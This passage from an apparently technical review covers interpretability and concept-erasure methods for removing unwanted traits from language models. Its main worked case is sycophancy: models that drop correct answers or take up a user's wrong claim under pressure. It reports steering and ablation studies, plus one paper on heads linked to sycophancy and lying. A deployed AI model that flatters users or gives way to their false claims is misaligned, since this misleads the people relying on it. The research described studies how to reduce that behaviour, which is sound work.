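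Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a funeral scene. Another, labelled as responding to drinks such as wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone.

The effect also depended on steering strength. A tennis latent at strength 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced mentions of coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. In general, steering in early layers made the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect.

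Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples don't show how often it does. The comparisons also rest on single samples of text, so the switch to soccer might have been chance. Even so, a developer trying to remove a fixation on coffee from this model would find more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their descriptions, five of them in layer 18, and could not rely on those descriptions to choose which ones to remove.

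### Why neither method finds the weights

These experiments show that researchers can often detect a trait in a model's activations and induce it by changing those activations. In some cases they can also suppress it while the model runs. But they cannot tell from a direction or a latent which weights normally produce the trait.

The residual stream is a sum, so the reading along a direction is also a sum. The method for computing v uses only the total, which could come from one large term or from hundreds of small ones. A developer would need to make very different cuts in the two cases.

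A steering check cannot show which weights usually produce a vector, because the researcher adds the vector by hand and the later layers receive the same vector whichever weights those are. Attribution has a similar limit, since its gradient measures how the answer depends on a latent, not how the latent became active.

To find the source, researchers have to trace the direction back to the individual terms, then remove the largest ones to see whether the trait disappears. *Steering at the Source* (2026) attributes control of a model's persona to a small group of heads in one attention layer.

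## Do a few neurons or attention heads carry a trait?

Researchers have studied the source of sycophancy more closely than that of almost any other trait. A sycophantic model may praise a weak plan, agree with a false claim, or drop a correct answer when the user doubts it. Most of the work concerns the last two, because it is easier to tell whether a model gave way when the correct answer is known.

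### Retraining about 3% of the neurons

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce sycophancy in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, by retraining only the neurons most closely linked to it. They worked in three stages:

1. They passed sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers through the model and used existing sparse autoencoders to turn the activations at several MLP layers into latents. A linear probe then learned to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
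2. They used the autoencoders' decoders to convert the probe's weights into a score for each neuron. Starting with the largest scores, they selected neurons until these made up 20% of the total. This took 3.2% of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.
3. They retrained the model with a gradient mask. Training computes a gradient for every weight, which determines how that weight changes. The mask multiplies the gradient by 1 for the selected neurons and by 0 for everything else, so only the selected neurons can change.

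The training examples paired leading questions with honest answers. One question, about the German Expressionist group Die Brücke, included the claim that an expert panel had unanimously settled on Impressionism as the answer. The loss also penalised outputs that moved too far from the original model's.

The table gives all the results, with the smaller model first in each cell. On the four Syco-Bench tests, a higher score means more sycophancy. The open-ended questions offer a sycophantic and a neutral answer, and high accuracy on the sycophantic cases indicates sycophancy. The last three rows show how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer, so a model that chose at random would score about 50%.

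| Test | Untrained | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning | Neurons from residual probe | Neurons from autoencoder probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking sides | −0.28 / 1.21 | −1.82 / −0.89 | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.42 |
| Mirroring | 4.39 / 4.25 | −0.36 / 5.22 | 4.34 / 3.64 | 2.35 / 1.51 | 2.68 / 1.80 |
| Attribution bias | 0.53 / 0.98 | −0.74 / 0.99 | −0.04 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 |
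| Delusion acceptance | 2.90 / 3.00 | 3.52 / 3.55 | 2.50 / 2.30 | 3.35 / 2.20 | 3.30 / 3.43 |
| Open-ended, sycophantic cases | 37.0% / 33.3% | 48.1% / 40.7% | 37.0% / 33.3% | 44.4% / 29.6% | 37.0% / 44.4% |
| Open-ended, neutral cases | 69.2% / 69.2% | 50.0% / 46.2% | 69.2% / 69.2% | 53.8% / 69.2% | 61.5% / 69.2% |
| Opinions on language research | 91.3% / 98.6% | 49.3% / 98.6% | 89.8% / 98.7% | 50.3% / 79.9% | 50.0% / 83.4% |
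| Political opinions | 50.2% / 74.2% | 49.1% / 74.6% | 50.1% / 74.0% | 86.4% / 92.2% | 79.6% / 86.1% |
| Philosophical opinions | 90.4% / 98.7% | 79.7% / 98.7% | 90.4% / 99.3% | 54.0% / 69.6% | 50.2% / 60.8% |

The synthetic-data method trains the model on examples that separate the truth from the user's opinion. Pinpoint tuning retrains 48 attention heads and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The method in the residual-probe column uses the three stages above, but trains the probe on raw activations.

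In the smaller model, sycophancy fell from 91% to 50% on language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The larger model changed in the same directions. O'Brien and colleagues write that sycophancy fell on all three sets, but in their own figures it rose on politics.

Even the drops in score are hard to interpret, because a score of about 50% could mean that the model ignores the user's opinion or that it can no longer tell the answers apart. All the tests measure sycophancy, so they can't show whether the model lost other abilities. There are only 53 open-ended questions, and the drop from 69.2% to 61.5% on the neutral cases is a difference of two answers.

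The experiment had no matched random control. The closest substitute is the residual probe, which scored the neurons very differently, yet retraining the neurons it selected worked about as well. This is evidence against the trait being located in one particular 3% of the neurons.

These may not have been neurons in the usual sense. The list of scores is as long as the vector that enters an MLP layer, but the layer has several times that many neurons. If the weights were laid out in the usual way, the mask unlocked the connections between every neuron in the layer and a few entries of the residual stream, so O'Brien and colleagues retrained a small share of every neuron's weights.

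### Attention heads that carry the user's opinion

The evidence for concentration is better in attention heads. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, put 817 factual questions to Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, then challenged each answer by asking whether the model was sure. Their sycophancy rate is

(correct answers that became incorrect) / (correct first answers)

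In Gemma, probes distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic exchanges with up to 99.6% accuracy from the residual stream and 97.3% from an MLP layer. Only a few attention heads, in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. The researchers then used the probes' directions to steer each kind of component away from sycophancy.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
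| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction in MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, although in Llama a random push accounted for 9 of the 27 points. Steering the MLP layers did no better than a random push, even though their probes were accurate. On two other sets of questions, steering the heads lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

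Steering shows that the heads can influence sycophancy, but the model may not normally depend on them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested this dependence more directly. They gave three open models multiple-choice science questions, once alone and once with a user claiming that a particular wrong answer was right. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the user's claim and incorrectly with it.

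They then used activation patching. While the model processed the prompt with the opinion, they replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the prompt without the opinion. This undoes whatever the opinion changed in that head and leaves its other work largely intact. The measure of success was

recovery = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

where D is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the user's answer. A recovery of 0 means patching made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

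In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the last token's residual stream around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. A few heads before layer 17 had a clearly different role from the heads that retrieve answers. Patching four of these early heads, out of 1,024 in the model, cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because of how the researchers chose the questions. Without that selection, the model would have changed its answers to about a third of the questions it reliably knew.

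The signal was more widely spread in the other two models. Patching ten heads left 18.6% of the sycophantic answers in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma-2. Setting one head to zero raised accuracy after a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points in Llama, compared with 16 in Mistral and 18 in Gemma-2.

Eight of the ten most important heads in Llama were the same whether the model wrote its own answer, the user corrected an earlier answer, or the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user expressed only doubt, the overlap fell to four of ten. Some of the heads specific to doubt seemed to suppress the model's first answer. Removing the opinion heads might therefore stop a model from adopting a user's wrong answer but leave it likely to abandon a right one when the user expresses doubt.

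Seven of the ten heads were already among the top ten before the model was trained as an assistant, though that training more than doubled the ten heads' strength. This suggests that their basic function is to pass on what someone has claimed. That information is often useful, for instance when the user is right. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with a wrong opinion or no opinion, so it is unclear how much useful information the model would lose without these heads. The heads could also contribute to other biases, a possible drawback that a later section discusses.

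Results from a much larger model are mixed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, about 1.1% of the total, that play a part in both sycophancy and lying. Replacing their outputs with averages changed sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points (confidence interval −10 to +17), which was indistinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads. Removing only a direction from the same heads changed it by 27 points. The paper suggests that the first result was null because other pathways may have compensated or the original rate may have left too little room for change.

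### Three kinds of sycophancy

If stated opinions and doubt work through different heads, sycophancy may be several traits rather than one. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) separated three possible modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote system prompts for a character who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters to gain approval, and one who gives way to avoid conflict. The model played each of these characters, plus a balanced, honest one, in 948 situations. In one situation, a manager presents misleading quarterly results and asks for the employee's approval.

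For each situation, Jain and colleagues subtracted the honest character's activations from each of the others'. From layer 14 onwards, a probe identified the mode perfectly, but it may have been detecting the system prompt, which was different for each mode. When they removed the characters and used different kinds of social pressure instead, a probe still reached 96.7%, though they acknowledge that the wording of the situations may have helped.

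They then tested whether a few directions were sufficient and necessary for each mode. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave them eight directions per mode. To test sufficiency, they ran the model with the honest prompt and added the mode's average difference along those eight directions:

sufficiency = (shift produced by the directions) / (shift produced by the full character)

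The result was 0.98 for flattery (standard deviation 0.34), 0.86 for warmth (2.30) and 0.40 for conflict avoidance (2.32), so only the flattery figure is reasonably stable across situations.

To test necessity, they ran the model in character and removed the mode's directions at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

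necessity = (KL_directions − KL_random) / (KL_layer − KL_random)

KL_random is the effect of removing equally many random directions, and KL_layer is the effect of setting the layer's whole output to zero. Necessity never exceeded 0.07, even with 32 directions removed. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes each mode redundantly.

This may be right, but the measure can't establish it, because setting a whole layer to zero damages grammar and knowledge as well as sycophancy. Suppose zeroing the layer does damage of 10, while removing the directions ends the flattery completely but changes the probabilities by only 0.5. With a random effect of 0, necessity would be 0.5/10 = 0.05. The figure of under 7% is a share of the damage to everything the layer does, so it doesn't show that most of the sycophancy survived. Later layers could also have restored the directions. The derailing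 experiment prevented this by ablating its direction at every layer.

The choice of layer also mattered. The three modes were easiest to tell apart at layer 18 of 42, but removing their directions there had almost no effect. Removing the warmth direction had about 80 times more effect at layer 22 than at layer 18, and removing the conflict avoidance direction had the most effect at layer 26. The predicted next words did not clearly diverge until about layer 23, and diverged most at layers 32 and 33. A researcher who looked only at layer 18 might have concluded that the modes were clearly distinct but had no influence on the output.

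Jain and colleagues also tested 96 attention heads. Removing any one of 26 heads disrupted warmth more than the other modes, but none was specific to flattery or conflict avoidance. Removing the ten most important heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a layer. The researchers compared the effect of removing two heads together with the sum of their separate effects. The ratio was between 0.16 and 0.28 for three pairs, whose heads they describe as interchangeable backups.

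Judging by their figures, though, the two heads probably push the output in partly opposite directions, so removing the second undoes some of the effect of removing the first, much as a second brain lesion can restore some sight. A ratio below one half means that removing both heads changed the output less than removing the more important one alone. If either head were enough, as with the neurons in the lighthouse example, the ratio would be above 1.

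### How later layers make up for a loss

The evidence for backup heads is better in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Three heads play a large part in writing the correct name. The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the separate effects.

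Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it in a seven-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and some later MLP layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score reduced it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the self-repair.

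*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads and found that it occurred but compensated only partly for a head's removal. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of one model, where no later layer could compensate. This is partly because normalisation rescales the residual stream before the model predicts the next word, so removing one contribution gives the others more weight.

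Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair was going on before the damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those main neurons and measured how much each later component supported the verdict, which within the normal range came close to a straight line:

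E = b + gλ

Here λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal activations, 0 when they push toward neither verdict, and −1 when they have the activations from the opposite statement. The constant b is the component's support when λ is 0, and g measures how that support changes with λ. If g is negative, the component acts as a counterweight to the main signal.

For example, take a counterweight with b = 1 and g = −3. In the intact model it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the right verdict. When a researcher neutralises the main neurons, λ falls to 0 and the contribution becomes 1. The component is following the same rule as before, though it may look as if it has started compensating for the loss. Of 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2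 small's name task also followed the rule, all as counterweights.

Setting a neuron to zero or to its average gives λ a different value for each prompt, which may be one reason measurements of self-repair vary so much. The experiments covered short, narrow tasks, so it is unclear how far the rule applies to flattery in a long answer.

Both kinds of compensation make a deletion less effective than expected, but a developer might find a counterweight before deleting anything, because it already responds to the main signal. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of that response from the weights alone. A completely dormant backup is harder to find because it looks irrelevant until the main part is gone.

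### Six neurons and the word "an"

Some behaviours depend on a handful of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They analysed ten million prompts without deciding in advance which behaviours to look for, then tested the groups on new prompts.

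One group of six neurons, spread over six layers between layers 2 and 14, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons changed the next-word probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99. In one example, the most likely next word changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. The researchers also tried keeping only the six neurons and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts, removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was then just 0.053.

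The group is therefore both necessary and sufficient within those layers, but no single neuron in it is necessary. With the other neurons in the six layers still removed, removing any one of the group's six neurons left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

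Groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Among the groups the researchers classified, 42.3% completed common phrases and 19.5% suppressed particular tokens. A habit of overusing one word or phrase resembles these behaviours more than sycophancy does, so it may be a better candidate for removal by cutting a small group of neurons. The search covered only MLP neurons at the last token of each prompt, so it would miss a disposition that depends on attention heads or develops over a whole answer.

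### Why retraining can succeed where deletion fails

Retraining a small part of a model, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could change its answers even if sycophancy were spread throughout the network. Suppose that 100 components each add 1 to the reading along a flattery direction. Deleting four of them leaves a total of 96, and the model flatters almost as much as before. But training any four of them to add −24 each would cancel the other 96 and bring the total to 0.

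Successful retraining, like steering, is therefore evidence that a part can influence a trait, but not that the trait was originally there. In this example, the 96 untouched components still push towards flattery, and the model avoids it only while the other four counteract them. Retraining several random sets of 3% of the neurons would show how much the choice of neurons matters.

With the four opinion heads in Llama, by contrast, researchers removed a signal and most of the behaviour disappeared. This may be because the user's opinion appears at one place in the text and the model uses it at another. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so the opinion has to pass through some of them, and in Llama it happens to pass mainly through a few. A fixation such as the one on goblins may have no such bottleneck, because mentioning a goblin in an answer about software doesn't require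 any information from the question.

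## What does the mathematics of concept erasure guarantee?

A developer who cannot find the weights behind a trait may still be able to delete the direction in the residual stream that they all write to. If nothing can write flattery there, it matters less which weights used to. Several results about this kind of deletion are theorems, so they are more certain than most findings about traits, but they guarantee less than the word "erasure" suggests.

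### Deleting one direction

Suppose the unit vector v represents a flowery prose style. Ablating v turns an activation vector h into

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the reading h·v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading h′·v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The same operation can be built into the weights. A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some vector x by a matrix W, so the developer replaces W with

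W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and vvᵀ is the table of products of v's entries. For the v above, I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) as before. Whatever x is, W′x has nothing along v. If the developer edits the embedding and every matrix and constant that writes to the stream, the model behaves as if someone were ablating v after every layer. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, point out that folding an ablation into the weights adds no computation when the model runs. Researchers have tried projection edits on emergent misalignment, as the next section describes.

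This edit is permanent, but it doesn't remove whatever computes the trait. The projection removes the part of every MLP neuron's value that lies along v, but it doesn't change the neuron's key, the pattern it detects. For example, a neuron that made the prose flowery when a sunset came up still fires at sunsets. If its value also has a component in another direction, the neuron still adds that component to the layer's output, and later layers may respond to it.

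The projection also affects other traits. Suppose the unit vector w represents warmth, which the developer wants to keep, and its cosine with v is 0.5. The projection turns w into w − 0.5v, whose squared length is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The model therefore keeps 75% of the squared length of its warmth signal, or 19% if the cosine is 0.9. A random direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions has an average squared cosine with w of 1/4,000, so deleting it removes almost none of the warmth signal. A fairer control than a random direction would be one that is unrelated to the style but as close to w as v is.

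### When a linear reader learns nothing

In Jiang's experiments, deleting the direction one probe used did not stop a new probe from reading the same information. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues worked out exactly what is needed to prevent this.

Let x be an activation vector and z a label, 1 for flowery text and 0 for plain. The activations *linearly guard* z if no predictor of the form b + w·x does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss (a family that includes the usual ways of penalising errors). Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to every entry of x having zero covariance with z, which means that the average activation is the same for flowery and plain text.

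The proof that equal averages are enough is short. A linear predictor's average output over a group of texts equals its output at the group's average activation. If the loss is convex, variation around that average output can't reduce the expected loss. The predictor therefore does no better than it would if every flowery text had the average flowery activation and every plain text the average plain one. If those two averages are equal, it does no better than a predictor that gives every text the same output.

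So an eraser only has to bring the averages together. Let μ be the overall average of x, Σ its covariance matrix, and δ the vector of covariances between x and z, which points along the difference between the two averages. For a concept with two values, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) comes down to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

No map of the form Px + b achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change. The averages differ only along δ, so moving points in any other direction adds distance without bringing the averages closer. Subtracting c·(x − μ)δ from each point x makes the averages equal when c·δ = 1. The mean squared change is smallest when c = Σ⁻¹δ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which gives the formula.

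LEACE can change the activations less than plain projection does. Suppose x has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and only the first has a different average in flowery text. Projecting out δ sets the first entry to 0, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first entry with its best linear prediction from the second, which is half the second entry, and the mean squared change is 0.75. The second entry has no linear relation to the style, so the prediction has no linear relation to it either. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when the activations have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, conditions that real activations rarely meet.

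The same example suggests why deleting a probe's direction works badly. The best linear probe would use weights proportional to (1, −0.5), because subtracting some of the second entry cancels noise in the first. Deleting that direction turns an average difference of (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.4), which a new probe can find. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), deletes probe directions repeatedly. Belrose and colleagues used both INLP and LEACE to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early Google language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

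A trait direction computed as a difference of averages is δ up to length. Projecting it out achieves linear guardedness on the texts used to compute it, but makes a larger change than necessary.

### LEACE on real activations

The guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, applied LEACE to seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On questions not used to fit the eraser, new probes distinguished each trait from its opposite with an average accuracy of 66.3%, down from 89.3%. Removing a random direction left the accuracy at 89.3%.

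The remaining 16 points above chance come from a rough estimate of δ, not a failure of the theorem, because each eraser was fitted to 120 examples in a space of well over a thousand dimensions. Razdan and Balamurugan also tried a soft filter that shrinks some directions without setting any to zero. It had no effect on probe accuracy, since a new probe can compensate with larger weights.

When LEACE is applied throughout a model, an edit at one layer changes what the next layer receives. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the erasers in order, passing the erased activations on before fitting the next one. They erased part-of-speech information from seven models and measured how well each still predicted text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly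 encoded grammar.

In Pythia-12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing by overall token frequency. Losing information about which words are nouns or verbs shouldn't by itself make a model worse than that. Even the smallest change that achieves guardedness evidently disrupted other things when repeated at every layer.

### A concept that LEACE cannot see

Irony can be a mismatch between a text's tone and the events it describes. Let a be +1 for cheerful wording and −1 for gloomy wording, and let b be +1 for good news and −1 for bad. Suppose a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their product z = ab is +1 when the text is sincere and −1 when it is ironic.

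| Wording (a) | News (b) | Product (z) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1, sincere |
| −1 | −1 | +1, sincere |
| +1 | −1 | −1, ironic |
| −1 | +1 | −1, ironic |

The average of (a, b) is (0, 0) for both sincere and ironic texts, so its covariance with the label is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, because no linear classifier can detect the irony. However, a classifier that uses the product of a and b can detect it perfectly. An MLP layer can also separate the two classes with two neurons, one responding to a + b and the other to −(a + b). Their outputs sum to |a + b|, which is 2 for sincere texts and 0 for ironic ones.

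Even a linear layer can reveal the erased concept if the model then picks the highest score. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that a classifier with two classes can't reveal a linearly erased concept, under certain assumptions, but that one with more classes can reveal it completely. In the irony example, four words with the scores a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b would each score highest in one row of the table, so the highest-scoring word would reveal z. A language model's final matrix is a classifier with one class for every token, so linear erasure just before that matrix doesn't guarantee that the concept will be absent from the words.

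Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every possible method of reading a concept from the activations is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, unless the eraser also destroys other information. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

Setting aside the difficulty of finding such an eraser, one can ask how much it would have to destroy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) answers this using entropy, H, which measures in bits how uncertain something is, and mutual information, I, the number of bits one thing reveals about another. Let x′ be the erased version of x. Erasure is perfect if I(x′; z) = 0, so that no reader of any kind can learn anything about z from x′. In that case

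I(x′; x) ≤ H(x | z)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about x that remains once the concept z is known. The argument depends on three assumptions: x takes finitely many values, each value belongs to one value of the concept, and the eraser sees only x. Under these assumptions H(x | z) = H(x) − H(z), so perfect erasure removes at least as many bits of information about x as the concept contains.

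In the irony example, x = (a, b) contains two bits and z contains one, so at most one bit can survive erasure. Keeping a and discarding b reaches this limit, since the tone of the wording alone reveals nothing about whether the text is ironic. Keeping b and discarding a works equally well. Either way, erasing irony must also remove information about the tone or the news, which nobody wanted to erase.

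The limit can be reached if the values in each group have the same probabilities, regardless of order, as they do for the sincere and ironic texts here. If one group has two equally likely values and the other has values with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more of the other information.

For a yes-or-no trait, the minimum information loss is at most one bit, which is small for a vector with thousands of entries. But the bound doesn't restrict which information survives or how it is encoded. The eraser can match up the values of the two groups arbitrarily, scrambling the activations without losing any more bits. The later layers of a language model were trained on the original activations and would probably work poorly on scrambled ones.

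### Nonlinear erasers

Practical nonlinear methods are designed to make the whole distribution of activations the same for both groups, not just the average. Researchers often test them on short biographies, erasing information about a person's gender and checking whether a classifier can still identify the person's profession.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still uses a projection, but trains it to keep only dimensions in which the two groups are indistinguishable. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) instead trains a series of small networks. Each reduces a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the activations and the concept are fully independent.

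In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder must produce a code independent of gender. The decoder must rebuild the original activation from the code and the person's gender, which forces the code to keep everything else.

All three report results on BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Always guessing the commoner gender would be right about 54% of the time.

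| Eraser | Gender accuracy afterwards | Profession accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Akbari and colleagues, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Akbari and colleagues, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
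| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The last three rows come from one comparison by Simai and colleagues. The other rows used different probes, so small differences between them and these three mean little. But a projection had to delete 618 of 768 dimensions to hide one binary attribute, far more than the single dimension LEACE needs to delete to hide it from linear probes.

How much erasure damages other information seems to depend on the model as well as the method. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using profession labels, reduced profession accuracy only mildly. Much of the accuracy loss in BERT may therefore come from how BERT mixes gender and profession information.

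Simai and colleagues also prove that if the code is exactly independent of the concept and the decoder rebuilds every activation exactly, the code keeps as much information as any perfect eraser could. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, and training is not guaranteed to achieve exact independence or exact reconstruction. The tests show only that particular probes did little better than chance.

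Most of these experiments passed the erased activations to a separate classifier rather than back into a language model. Simai and colleagues tried something close to putting them back, for toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. They added only the difference between the decoder's toxic and non-toxic versions of each activation, because replacing the whole activation at every token would have let the decoder's errors build up. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a fixed direction instead lowered it to 0.076, with slightly less fluent text. At three times the strength, the new method lowered toxicity to 0.018, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 6.86.

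### When the trait goes with the task

Erasing a trait causes a further problem when the trait is associated with a task. For example, flowery prose is more common in poems than in software manuals. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a concept and a task are associated, no representation can keep a linear signal for the task while hiding the concept from linear probes both overall and within each task group.

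Suppose 80% of flowery answers and 20% of plain ones are poems. A linear score for "this is a poem" is 1 for every poem and 0 for everything else, so it averages 0.8 over the flowery answers and 0.2 over the plain ones. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. One way to make them equal is to lower the score of every flowery answer by 0.6.

| | Plain answers | Flowery answers before erasure | Flowery answers after erasure |
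|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The averages are now equal. But the score can now be used to tell which poems are flowery, and flowery poems have become harder to distinguish from plain prose.

He and colleagues measured both effects in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, a linear reader's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

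They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903 on new photographs, depending on the image model.

An earlier paper, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), adds a condition to LEACE that protects the covariance between the activations and the task. This can't escape the conflict, because it still equalises the overall averages. He et al. instead equalise the averages within each task group and let the overall averages differ. On the X-rays, this restored the linear reader's AUROC to 0.865, and the attacker did about as well as before, at 0.767.

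For a fixation on creatures, the second target is probably closer to what a developer wants. Creatures belong in fairy tales more than in answers about software, so an eraser that had to make them equally predictable from both would damage the fairy tales. The theorem applies to any activations, but He et al. tested the variant only on image models, so nobody has yet shown that it helps with a language model's habits.

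### Erasing a trait can leave it switched on

All these definitions concern whether someone can tell from the activations that a trait is present, but a developer wants the trait to be absent. LEACE leaves the average activation unchanged. Suppose the reading along a flattery direction is 3 in flattering answers and 1 in candid ones, and the developer fits the eraser to equal numbers of each. Every reading then becomes 2, so the erasure is perfect because the reading no longer distinguishes flattering answers from candid ones. But if the later layers produce flattery whenever the reading exceeds 1.5, the model now flatters everyone.

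Plain projection sets the reading to 0, which would end the flattery in this example. But a reading of 0 doesn't always mean no flattery. If candid answers had a reading of −3 and flattering ones −1, setting the reading to 0 would push the model further towards flattery.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

The theorems also apply to one vector at a time, whereas a transformer computes with many. Suppose one token's vector holds the tone of the irony example and another's holds the news. Neither vector alone contains any information about irony, even for a nonlinear classifier, so a perfect eraser applied to each token separately has nothing to remove. An attention head in the next layer can then combine the two in one vector, and an MLP can compute whether they match.

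Later layers may also rebuild information erased from an earlier one. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, its predictions suffered only mildly until layer 8 and most at layer 11, although probes detected parts of speech best in earlier layers. They take this to mean that the concept has its effect around layer 11. It could also be that after an early erasure, enough layers remained to recompute each word's part of speech from the surrounding words.

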